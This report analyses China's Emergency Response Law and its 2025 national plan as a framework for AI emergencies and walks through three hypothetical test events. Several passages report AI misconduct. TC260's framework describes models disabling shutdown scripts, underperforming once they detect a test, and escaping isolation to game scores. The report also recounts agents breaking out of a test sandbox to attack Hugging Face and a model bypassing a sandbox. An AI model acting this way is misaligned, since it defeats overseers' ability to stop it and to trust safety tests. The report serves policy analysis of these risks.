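# China's Emergency Response Law and national emergency plans as a framework for AI emergencies

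## How China's emergency system was built and how it is arranged

China's government handles floods, mine explosions, epidemics and riots under one statute, the Emergency Response Law, and a set of plans headed by the National Overall Emergency Response Plan (the National Plan). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which legislates between the congress's yearly sessions, adopted the law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the current National Plan in February 2025. Both the law and the plan cover what Chinese law calls emergency events (突发事件), which are sudden natural disasters, accident disasters, public health events or social safety events that cause or may cause serious social harm and need emergency measures.

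Artificial intelligence appears once in each text. Article 56 of the revised law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), lists AI with cloud computing and big data as a technology officials should use more in emergency work. The National Plan, whose text is in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, includes AI safety in a long list of things officials should monitor, along with the weather, epidemics and unusual financial movements. Neither text has instructions for loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human direction and that its operators cannot promptly stop or reverse. Neither has instructions for a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials would still use these rules if such an event happened tomorrow, and the general provisions cover who takes charge, who must report, and what a government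 may close or requisition.

### From SARS to the 2007 law

Before 2003 China wrote emergency plans for individual hazards, and an event that fitted none of them had no plan. *Research progress and application of emergency plans in China* (Xiong, Lv and colleagues, 2023) traces the first of these plans to the late 1980s. In the following decade the State Council issued a plan for destructive earthquakes, the commission in charge of the defence industry led the drafting of a nuclear plan, and nuclear power companies wrote plans for their own plants.

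SARS, a previously unknown respiratory disease, appeared in November 2002, infected more than 5,000 people in China and killed close to 350, according to *Before COVID-19, there was SARS*, an essay from Singapore Management University's SMU City Perspectives. Xue and Zhong, in *Turning Danger to Opportunities*, argue that weaknesses in the old emergency system hampered the response. Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *The public health emergency management system in China*, call the public health side of that system fragile before the outbreak. Since the late 1990s, Chinese scholars had been reading about the "risk society", the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society whose own science and technology produce new dangers. According to the SMU essay, this reading had given officials a vocabulary for reform by the time they had mostly contained SARS in July 2003.

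That same month the General Office of the State Council set up a working group to organise the writing of emergency plans across government. The design that came out of these years is called "one plan, three systems" (一案三制). The "plan" is a set of written emergency plans. The three systems are institutions (which bodies exist and who answers to whom), mechanisms (working routines such as monitoring, reporting and mobilising) and law. English translations of the phrase vary, but they describe the same design. Xiong and colleagues write "one case, three systems", while PreventionWeb's *The disaster and emergency management system in China* uses "One Planning Plus Three Systems" and calls the mechanisms a "regulatory system".

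The plans came before the law. Officials had largely finished the first set in 2005, and a State Council decision that year put the overall plan into effect, but it was not made public until 8 January 2006, so some writers date it to 2005 and others to 2006. According to China Daily's *China issues emergency response plan* (2006), the plan made the State Council the highest body in emergency management and called for an office under it to collect information and coordinate. China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006) described a colour code running from red to blue and a duty to report major emergencies to the State Council within four hours. It also noted that in the preceding months China had had contaminated drinking water, outbreaks of bird flu and a series of mine accidents. The office followed on 10 April 2006. According to *State Council Circular Establishes Emergency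 Response Office* (2006), a note by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), it handled natural disasters, industrial and environmental accidents, health emergencies and threats to public order, which are roughly today's four categories.

China had a general emergency plan for a year and a half before the legislature passed a general emergency statute on 30 August 2007. Chinese commentators called it a "dragon head" law, meaning that it leads the other disaster laws. Its official English text, the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), already contains most of the arrangements that officials use now: the four categories of emergency, four grades of seriousness, a county government that acts first, and a State Council that handles the most serious cases under the Premier's leadership. A severe winter in the south and the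 Wenchuan earthquake tested the system within a year, and the government issued further guidelines on the problems it found.

### The new ministry and the revision after COVID-19

In 2018 the government created the Ministry of Emergency Management, which absorbed the State Council's emergency office and the disaster functions of several other ministries. The new ministry took responsibility for natural disasters and accidents, while the National Health Commission kept health emergencies and the Ministry of Public Security kept social safety events. The National Plan of 2025 assigns environmental emergencies to the environment ministry and makes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinator for cybersecurity, network data security and information security events. The plan classifies all of these as accident disasters, so even within that category the Ministry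 of Emergency Management is one of several lead bodies.

COVID-19 set off the next round of lawmaking. In April 2020 the NPC Standing Committee drew up a special legislative plan to fix the gaps in public health legislation that the pandemic had exposed, and the plan included the Emergency Response Law (Changhao 2024, *June 2024*, an issue of the newsletter NPC Observer Monthly). The Singapore essay, written that spring, acknowledged early mistakes and misjudgements but maintained that China had been capable of responding because it already had a playbook. The Chinese government found more fault with the rules themselves. In December 2021 the justice minister of the time presented the draft to the legislature, and his speech, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (Tang 2024), lists six problems. The leadership arrangements no longer matched the reorganised government. Weaknesses in how information was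 reported and published hurt both speed and accuracy. Supplies were inadequately organised, and response capacity needed strengthening. Volunteers and private organisations had too small a role, and the rules protecting people and companies from harm by the responders were unclear.

Sixteen bodies helped draft the law, led by the justice ministry. The legislature read the draft in December 2021, December 2023 and June 2024, and adopted it on 28 June 2024, to take effect on 1 November. The bill had carried a longer title, the Emergency Response and Management Law, but legislators dropped it at the last reading, reasoning that the old name was well known and that "response" could include "management".

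The revised law has a new chapter on management and command. The law now expressly allows governments to restrict people's movement and impose "closed management" of an area, both used during the pandemic. Officials' reporting duties are stricter, and anyone who collects personal data for an emergency must destroy it afterwards, with narrow exceptions. The 2007 law already required measures to be proportionate to the harm, and the revision adds that officials must adjust them promptly as circumstances change. Changhao praises this requirement and the new protection for vulnerable groups but doubts that officials would follow them faithfully in a real emergency, given what some of them did under COVID-19. The same doubt is relevant to AI, since several of the provisions that would matter most in an AI emergency date from this revision and have had little testing under pressure.

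The National Plan completed the rebuilding. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced it on 25 February 2025. The same notice repealed the 2005 decision that had put the old plan into effect.

### How law, plan and command body differ

A statute, a plan and a command body do different jobs, and an official facing a new kind of event needs all three.

Under the Emergency Response Law, a government may requisition equipment, close premises and demand information, and a company must report an accident and try to contain it. These rules apply to emergency events as defined in Article 2. The article makes an exception for public health emergencies regulated by the infectious disease law or another statute. In those cases that statute applies, and the Emergency Response Law covers any gaps. In a report printed in the official gazette, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee stated more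 broadly that the Emergency Response Law is the basic and comprehensive law for the whole field, and that specialised laws take precedence over it.

Article 28 of the Emergency Response Law requires each emergency plan to cover the chain of command and each body's duties, arrangements for prevention and warning, the procedure for handling the event, supplies and support, and recovery measures. The National Plan does this in outline for every emergency. Below it, special plans each cover one kind of emergency that involves several departments, and departmental plans each cover one ministry's own field. Local governments and companies also write their own plans. The National Plan leaves many operational details to the special and departmental plans. For example, it creates four levels of national response but leaves those plans to set the conditions for starting each level. An event without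 its own plan is therefore handled under general rules that lack some of these details.

Having emergency plans also does not guarantee that they can be carried out. Xiong and colleagues reviewed two decades of Chinese research and practice, covering plans for kinds of emergencies that China had long experience with. They found that the public knew little about the plans, departments coordinated poorly, and organisations paid too little attention to training and implementation.

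A command body (应急指挥机构) runs the emergency response. Local governments at county level and above must have one, and they can add others for particular kinds of event. At the national level, the central leadership sets one up when needed. Under Article 20 of the law, a command body's orders have the same force as those of the government that created it. That government is legally responsible for them, which mattered to the drafters because a temporary body disappears when the emergency ends. Governments must also file emergency decisions with the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level, and report to it when the response is over.

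### The four phases

The law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The 2024 revision kept the 2007 law's sequence and its separate chapter for each phase.

For prevention and preparedness, governments write plans, assess risks, stock supplies and train rescue teams before an emergency happens. County governments must find and register sources of danger in their area that could easily lead to a natural disaster, an accident or a health emergency. They must also inspect these regularly and order the organisations concerned to take precautions. Every organisation must have a safety management system and check its premises for hazards.

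Governments set up monitoring points and databases for known dangers and feed the data into a national information system. When officials conclude that an event is likely, they ask specialists to assess its probability and severity, and the local government can then announce a warning period. During that period, it can put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people, or close places at risk, depending on the warning level.

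Response and rescue begins when an event occurs. The government in charge must immediately start its emergency response, state the level, expected duration and planned measures, and report to the government above it. It may set up an on-site headquarters to direct everyone who enters the scene. The permitted measures differ between social safety events and the other three categories. For a riot, the measures include separating violent parties and guarding government buildings. For an industrial accident, they include controlling the source of danger and halting activities that could spread the harm.

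Recovery begins when officials formally announce that the response is over. They then assess the losses, compensate and rebuild, and investigate the event's cause. For an especially major event, Xinhua's text of the National Plan provides for an investigation team from the State Council or from departments authorised by the central leadership. The team reports on causes and responsibility to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and makes the result public in accordance with the rules.

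The phases have equal standing on paper, but according to the policy brief that PreventionWeb summarises, most of the plans concentrated on response and gave less attention to preparedness and recovery. The brief called for one department to coordinate all phases. The central government still treats the problem as unresolved. In June 2026 the State Council released a programme for the emergency system up to 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the programme focuses on shifting the governance model toward "pre-emptive prevention" and lists 17 key projects. The tasks Xinhua describes concern workplace safety and natural disasters, the part of the field that the Ministry of Emergency Management handles.

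The balance between phases matters more for AI than for floods. Rescuers can still do much of their work after the water has risen, but if a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) have leaked, or copies of an agent are running on machines in several countries, officials needed to do a good part of their work in the first two phases.

### Categories, scales and territory

Officials sort every emergency event into one of four categories. Natural disasters include floods, earthquakes and forest fires. Accident disasters (事故灾难) include industrial, transport and nuclear accidents and, in the National Plan, cybersecurity, network data security and information security events. Public health events include epidemics, mass poisonings and unsafe food or medicine. Social safety events (社会安全事件) include crime, terrorism, mass unrest, and financial or foreign-related incidents. The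 National Plan adds that events of different kinds often overlap or trigger each other, and that officials should then analyse the particular case and coordinate the response.

China uses three scales to measure different things about an event. They are easy to mix up, partly because officials number the steps of all three from one to four.

| Scale | What it measures | Steps, from highest to lowest | Where it applies |
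|---|---|---|---|
| Event grade | How serious the event is, by harm and reach | Especially major, major, larger, general | Natural disasters, accident disasters and public health events; social safety events have separate grading rules |
| Warning level | How urgent and how dangerous a coming event looks | Red, orange, yellow, blue | The same three categories, when a warning is possible |
| Response level | How intensely a government acts once a response starts | Level one to level four | All four categories |

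A warning's color and an event's grade can differ: a typhoon can bring a red warning, weaken at sea, and end as a general event. Even state media confuse the scales. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025), an explainer for foreign readers from the state broadcaster's English channel, distinguishes warnings from responses but says the response level determines who is in charge. Under the National Plan, that depends on the event's grade, as officials first judge it. A province normally commands the response to an especially major or major event, a city to a "larger" one, and a county to a general one. The response level describes how much effort goes into the response.

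The system is based on territorial management (属地管理), the rule that the government of the place where an event happens has the main responsibility for handling it. The county government must act at once and report upward, and if it cannot control the harm, the government above it takes over. Where a law or administrative regulation puts a State Council department in charge instead, local governments assist.

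### The Party's place in the 2025 plan

The largest change between the two overall plans is in who issues the plan and who commands the response. The State Council issued the 2005 plan, which put the State Council at the top. The 2007 law followed the same pattern, and its general provisions did not mention the Communist Party. Under that law, the State Council, led by the Premier, made decisions on the most serious emergencies, and local command bodies were made up of government leaders and officers of the army and the armed police.

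The 2024 revision added the Party to the statute. Article 4 now states that emergency work upholds the Party's leadership, with Party committees leading and governments carrying responsibility. Beneath the Party, the State Council keeps its earlier role, making decisions under the Premier (Article 19) and drawing up the national overall plan (Article 26).

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued that plan four months after the revised law took effect. The official gazette's table of contents lists it under both names, with the Party's first (State Council, 2025). The plan itself follows the same order. For an especially major event, the Central Committee and the State Council decide together, and the national command body draws its members from Party departments, government ministries, the military and local leaders. In a province, city or county, the heads of the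 Party committee and of the government jointly lead the command body, whereas the law mentions only the head of government. Responders can form temporary Party organisations at the scene, and the Party's Central Propaganda Department may share control of what the public learns about a national-level response. The plan also refers to the CAC by its Party name, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, although both names refer to the same organisation.

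It is harder to tell how much of this is new in substance. A provincial Party secretary also outranked the governor in 2005, so the older texts don't show that the Party stayed out of emergency management. Tang said the revision was meant to write Party leadership and the results of earlier institutional reforms explicitly into law. Writing it down still matters to anyone who needs a decision quickly or wants to contest one. The plan makes local Party and government leaders jointly answerable for the handling of an emergency, and wrongdoers answer under Party regulations as well as state law. However, the statute's rule on legal responsibility for a command body's orders names only the government that set the body up. Read literally, this means a company that objects to an emergency order can hold that government liable, even where the Party secretary made the decision.

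## The AI events Chinese authorities foresee, and three test events

Since 2024, Chinese officials have described possible AI emergencies in growing detail, mostly in non-binding documents. They have written about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping from tests, cyberattacks that come without warning, and models that help people make weapons. None of these documents is an emergency plan, but they show which events an official in Beijing would recognise when first reported.

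### The leadership's call for an emergency system

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's leadership group of about two dozen people, held its first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI. At the session, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The newsletter also reported two earlier statements by senior officials. The CAC's director asked for standards on AI emergency response in August 2024, and in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, told an audience in Davos that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect.

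Xi's request for monitoring, warning and emergency response follows the order of the phases in the Emergency Response Law. A speech by Xi has no legal force, but officials treat it as a reason to draft something, and his phrases soon appear in technical documents. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two months later, the national AI safety framework included both that idea and his request.

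### Three versions of the safety framework

That framework is the fullest official account of what could go wrong with AI. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates keep the CAC influential in AI policy. The framework is advisory. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note on the 2024 version, calls it non-binding. In the 2026 preface, TC260 says only that it hopes to build consensus on how to prevent AI risks.

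TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered loss of control and dangerous capabilities. The committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. It also noted that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design and produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

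Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In it, TC260 wrote that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then begin to gather resources and seek power. It also added a principle about preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists new principles for grading AI risks among the main changes. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the committee had become more concerned about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

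In 2024 and 2025 TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of it as having already happened. Citing industry reports, the committee writes that some models kept working after being told to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real external systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests can be trusted.

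The framework's entry on autonomous cyberattacks comes closest to describing an emergency. In it, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms its own intention to attack, and breaks into information systems. TC260 writes that in serious cases this could lead to large-scale cybersecurity events without warning (大范围无预警的网络安全事件). The police would have no human attacker to look for, and without a warning, officials would miss the chance to use their warning-period powers.

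Another entry covers open-source models. People may remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and developers cannot update or repair every copy. TC260 doesn't present this as an emergency, but if officials discovered a dangerous capability in a published model, they could not recall it as they would contaminated milk powder.

The preface goes further than either earlier version on the speed of change. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models and algorithms that learn and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on Chinese AI safety, highlights the same line. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, which gives some idea of how many developers the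 authorities would have to watch.

The framework's fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. It does not assign this work to any body or set a threshold for starting a response. Appendices cover risk grading and agent management. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion article in OhmyNews, there are five risk levels, and developers should give each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs, and human approval for high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, they should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running.

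These risk levels are different from the event grades in the Emergency Response Law. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Officials can assess all three before an event occurs. A high-risk system could cause a low-grade event, and vice versa.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, after drafting it with research institutes and companies. The companies that would have to report an AI emergency therefore had some part in describing such emergencies.

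### Law and policy on AI

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only statute among the recent texts on AI risk. In October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee added a clause that commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the clause signals continued policy attention but creates no new legal requirements. A developer whose agents escaped would have the same duties under the law as any other company with a security incident. The same issue also covers TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services, which mentions the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

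On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a more specific policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning (planting bad data to distort a model's behaviour), manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers are to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, which are roughly the steps a developer would take in the first hours of an emergency.

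These points have modest legal weight, although news reports describe them as requirements. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a guide for companies by practising lawyers, calls the text a policy document that shows where regulators are heading. The agencies titled it an "implementing opinion" (实施意见), a type of document that normally carries no penalties of its own. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, said would be the world's first. Companies in China must comply with mandatory national standards, so a clause in it on stopping or reporting a runaway agent would bind them.

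A general AI law is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Chinese experts have written unofficial drafts, including new ones that AI Safety in China covered in October 2026. An updated draft from 2025 included protection for whistleblowers, which would help in an emergency.

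### Which emergencies worry which officials

Chinese officials don't all foresee the same AI event. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, discussed five AI security challenges at a press conference. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports her account of recent incidents at several technology giants, in which advanced models got past sandboxes (closed environments for testing software) during safety tests and gained access to real production systems. She called for particular vigilance about this. She spoke more mildly about biology, saying that AI had lowered the barriers to entry in fields such as biology and genetics. She described the danger as violations of research ethics and did not mention an outbreak.

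Twelve days later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described a different threat in a magazine that the CAC manages. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, summarises his article, which is mostly about hostile forces. Chen wrote of fabricated political rumours, foreign spying and AI that finds and exploits software flaws. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical information infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive prevention and control system set up quickly.

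If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Wang's bureau would probably see it as a safety failure of the kind she had described, while Chen's ministry might see it as an attack. Both readings could be reasonable for the first day or two, and the choice would affect which agencies took part in the response.

Some official and semi-official writing gives these dangers a low priority. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 flags the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found nothing in it on other ways AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, such as help with a pathogen. The same issue of the newsletter describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it was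 unlikely in the near term. The report predates the incidents of summer 2026, and Wang's press conference suggests that the CAC, at least, no longer holds that view.

Still, Beijing generally treats AI as governable. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. In practice the authorities would often depend on the developer or the victim to notice a problem. When American executives called for slower development in September, Chinese state media dismissed the idea as a plan to preserve US dominance. The foreign ministry was more measured the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes the ministry's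 spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI under control.

### Real incidents in 2026

The incidents behind Wang's warning included an attack on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into the platform's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. METR thought their main motive was to find out how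 the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face said it analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Chinese developers cite uses like this as a reason to publish weights, but a dangerous model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are public.

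Reuters reported that the following month Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The report gives no detail on how the model did this or whether it reached anything outside the sandbox. It is much weaker evidence than there is for the Hugging Face attack, on which both the developer and outside investigators published findings. The report is still some evidence that this behavior isn't limited to American models.

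Other cases have since become public. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The writer puts the true number above 80, though this is a personal tally by someone who sells security services. The delays in detection and disclosure are more revealing than these counts. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

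### Three test events

The three events below are hypothetical. Each tests a different part of the emergency system, and together they cover most of what Chinese officials have said they fear from advanced models.

| Test event | What happens | What officials know at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped-agents event | Agents made by a developer in Hangzhou, running in data centres in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, enter company systems in five provinces | Intrusions are under way, but the losses remain unknown for 48 hours |
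| Pathogen-help event | A test finds that a model gives substantial help with a pathogen, and the model's weights are already public | The test result; nobody has yet come to harm |
| Foreign-agents event | Agents belonging to a US laboratory enter a Chinese hospital's network | A hospital has an intruder, and the people who run the agents are abroad |

The escaped-agents event resembles the Hugging Face attack, but takes place in China and has more victims. Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang, a coastal province with a large technology industry, while Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are inland regions with many data centres. The developer's managers, the machines running the agents and the damaged companies are therefore under different governments. As many as eight provincial-level governments could be involved, if the five affected provinces don't include Zhejiang, Guizhou or Inner Mongolia.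 Under territorial management, several of these governments could claim or decline the main responsibility.

The assumption that officials would have no loss figures for forty-eight hours is cautious. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to connect it with its own agents, and some of the later incidents stayed hidden for months. The affected companies might notice odd activity at different times, and each might assume that an ordinary hacker was responsible. Officials would have to decide how serious the event was without loss figures, and the agents might still be running.

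In the pathogen-help event, "substantial help" means the model gives a person without specialist training a significantly better chance of producing a dangerous pathogen than textbooks and a search engine would. The finding comes from a test, so officials have a laboratory report rather than patients or damaged computers. The developer can take the model off its website, but people in China and elsewhere have already downloaded copies. Nobody knows who they are or whether any of them intends harm.

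There is less real-world evidence for this event than for escaped agents. Concordia AI announced in August 2026 that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, but a test score does not show that anyone is making a pathogen. The event is still worth including because it tests how an emergency system handles a danger that has not yet caused harm. A system that waits for casualties would not respond, but acting on every worrying test result would soon exhaust its staff.

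The foreign-agents event physically affects only one hospital in one city, and the local government can send people there within the hour. But it can't order the American laboratory to switch the agents off. There is a partial precedent in Australia, where the government's Medicare portal was among the outside systems that agents reached in 2026.

Hospital staff would see unfamiliar activity on their network and perhaps locked or altered patient records. They could not tell whether a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or a badly supervised experiment was behind it. The laboratory might not know either that its agents had left their test environment. Thorbecke argues for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. Without them, the hospital might have to rely on diplomats for its first useful information about the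 intruder, while doctors decided which machines they could safely disconnect.

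## Classifying an AI event under the four legal categories

Officials who learn of an AI event have to decide whether it is an emergency event and, if so, which of the four categories it belongs to. The answers affect which national body coordinates the response, how officials grade the event, and whether they can issue a colour-coded warning. The legislature settled the categories long before anyone had to apply them to software that acts on its own. Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law repeats word for word the definition in Article 3 of the 2007 statute, as printed in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (2007).

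### The tests in Article 2

Article 2 covers events that are sudden, cause or may cause serious social harm, need emergency measures, and belong to one of the four categories.

The escaped-agents event fairly clearly meets the first three requirements. The agents are inside company systems in five provinces, and somebody has to stop them. Officials won't know the losses for 48 hours, but they don't need to, because Article 2 covers harm that an event may cause as well as harm it has caused.

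The social harm is less clearly serious in the foreign-agents event. Article 2 sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, but the threshold can't be very high, since the lowest of the four grades is for events that a county can normally handle. Still, if the agents copied a few files and left, the hospital's technicians could deal with the intrusion under ordinary cybersecurity rules. If doctors lost access to patient records during treatment, few officials would deny that the harm was serious. Officials wouldn't know on the first morning which had happened, but Article 2 includes events that "may cause" serious harm, so they could treat the intrusion as an emergency until they found out.

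An event counts as an emergency only if it requires emergency measures and regulators can't deal with it using their everyday powers. The pathogen-help event might fail this test. The CAC could probably get Chinese platforms to take the model down without an emergency response, and no emergency measure would recall the copies that people already have. But officials might also want hospitals to watch for unusual infections, suppliers of genetic material to check their orders, and health authorities to move stocks of medicine. Everyday AI regulation doesn't provide for any of these steps. The need for them depends on how likely misuse is, which officials would have to judge from a laboratory report.

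"Sudden" is hard to apply to a gradual loss of control, which none of the three test events involves. Suppose a company's agents gain a few more permissions every month, until staff can't remove the agents without shutting down the business. The company has lost control, but not on any particular day. The National Plan lists drought among natural disasters, and droughts take weeks or months to develop, so "sudden" can't mean instantaneous. *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传提纲*, a publicity outline for the 2007 law on Jilin University's website, explains that emergencies generally develop through a process. The outline has no legal force, but it supports the reading that an event can build up slowly and still be sudden when it breaks out.

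On that reading, a gradual loss of control would become an emergency event once ordinary management could no longer contain it. That point would be hard to recognise in practice. Officials can follow a drought through reservoir levels and have long experience of when to act on them, but a company whose staff have got used to each small step towards losing control may see no reason to call the government at any particular point.

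### AI's place in the National Plan

Section 1.3 of the plan gives a wide range of examples for each category. Natural disasters include drought, landslides and marine disasters. Accidents include workplace accidents, oil spills at sea, failures of public facilities, and cybersecurity, network data security and information security events. Public health events include animal diseases and clusters of unexplained illness. Social safety events include crime, terrorism, ethnic and religious incidents, and foreign-related emergencies.

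AI is not on any of these lists. The plan mentions it only in section 3.2.1, which covers monitoring. This casts doubt on the claim in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". The paper bases this claim on the plan's list of areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", which includes AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases.

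The Chinese text supports a weaker claim. Section 3.2.1 lists things for officials to watch for early signs of something that could set off an emergency event. The list includes 人工智能安全, which can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", but it doesn't mention AI incidents. It also includes many things that aren't emergencies, such as traffic conditions, objects in space, and where people are and how they move. The phrase "mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防) comes from the next clause, not the list. That clause calls for combining professional monitoring with monitoring by the public.

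The drafters evidently thought that AI could lead to an emergency, but the plan doesn't make AI incidents a type of emergency event. Its monitoring list also includes plant pests, so the list is poor evidence of how severe an AI emergency the drafters had in mind. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. TC260's safety frameworks, which they also cite, are much better evidence for that than the monitoring list. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency" mainly for catastrophes, with dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, whereas an emergency event in Chinese law can be small enough for a county to handle.

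Section 1.3 does not list AI incidents, so an official has to argue that an incident belongs in a particular category instead of having one from the start.

### Open lists and a closed set of categories

The official has some room to argue, because the lists in section 1.3 are open-ended and don't exclude AI merely by not mentioning it. All four begin with "mainly include" (主要包括). The lists of natural disasters and accident disasters end with "and so on" (等). The public health list ends with other events that seriously affect the public's life and health, and the social safety list with other sudden events that affect markets or social stability.

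The set of categories, however, is closed. Article 2 names four, with no "and so on", and a plan made under the law can't add a fifth. The system therefore covers an AI event only if it fits one of the four.

The catch-all phrases also have limits. The one for public health covers only events that harm life and health, and the one for social safety covers only events that harm markets and stability. An AI event that causes neither kind of harm qualifies under neither phrase. The "and so on" after accident disasters has no such limit, but it follows a list of accidents and technical failures, and a lawyer would expect any unlisted event to resemble them. An AI system that its operators can't stop resembles those events more than it resembles an epidemic or a riot. Officials can immediately rule out only natural disasters, since people make and run AI systems.

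### Escaped agents as an accident disaster

Officials hardly need the open ending to classify the escaped-agents event. It is a cybersecurity event because software has broken into company networks. The plan classifies emergencies by what happens and where, not by the technology behind them. A train crash caused by an AI system, for example, would be a transport accident. The lack of any mention of AI therefore matters less than it first seems, at least for events in which agents attack or damage computer systems.

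Chinese practice also suggests that an AI event would be treated as a cybersecurity incident. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services takes its ten incident categories from the existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese companies in early 2026, two cybersecurity bodies issued public warnings about it: the national computer emergency response team and the industry ministry's vulnerability database. Officials would probably turn to the same bodies if agents escaped.

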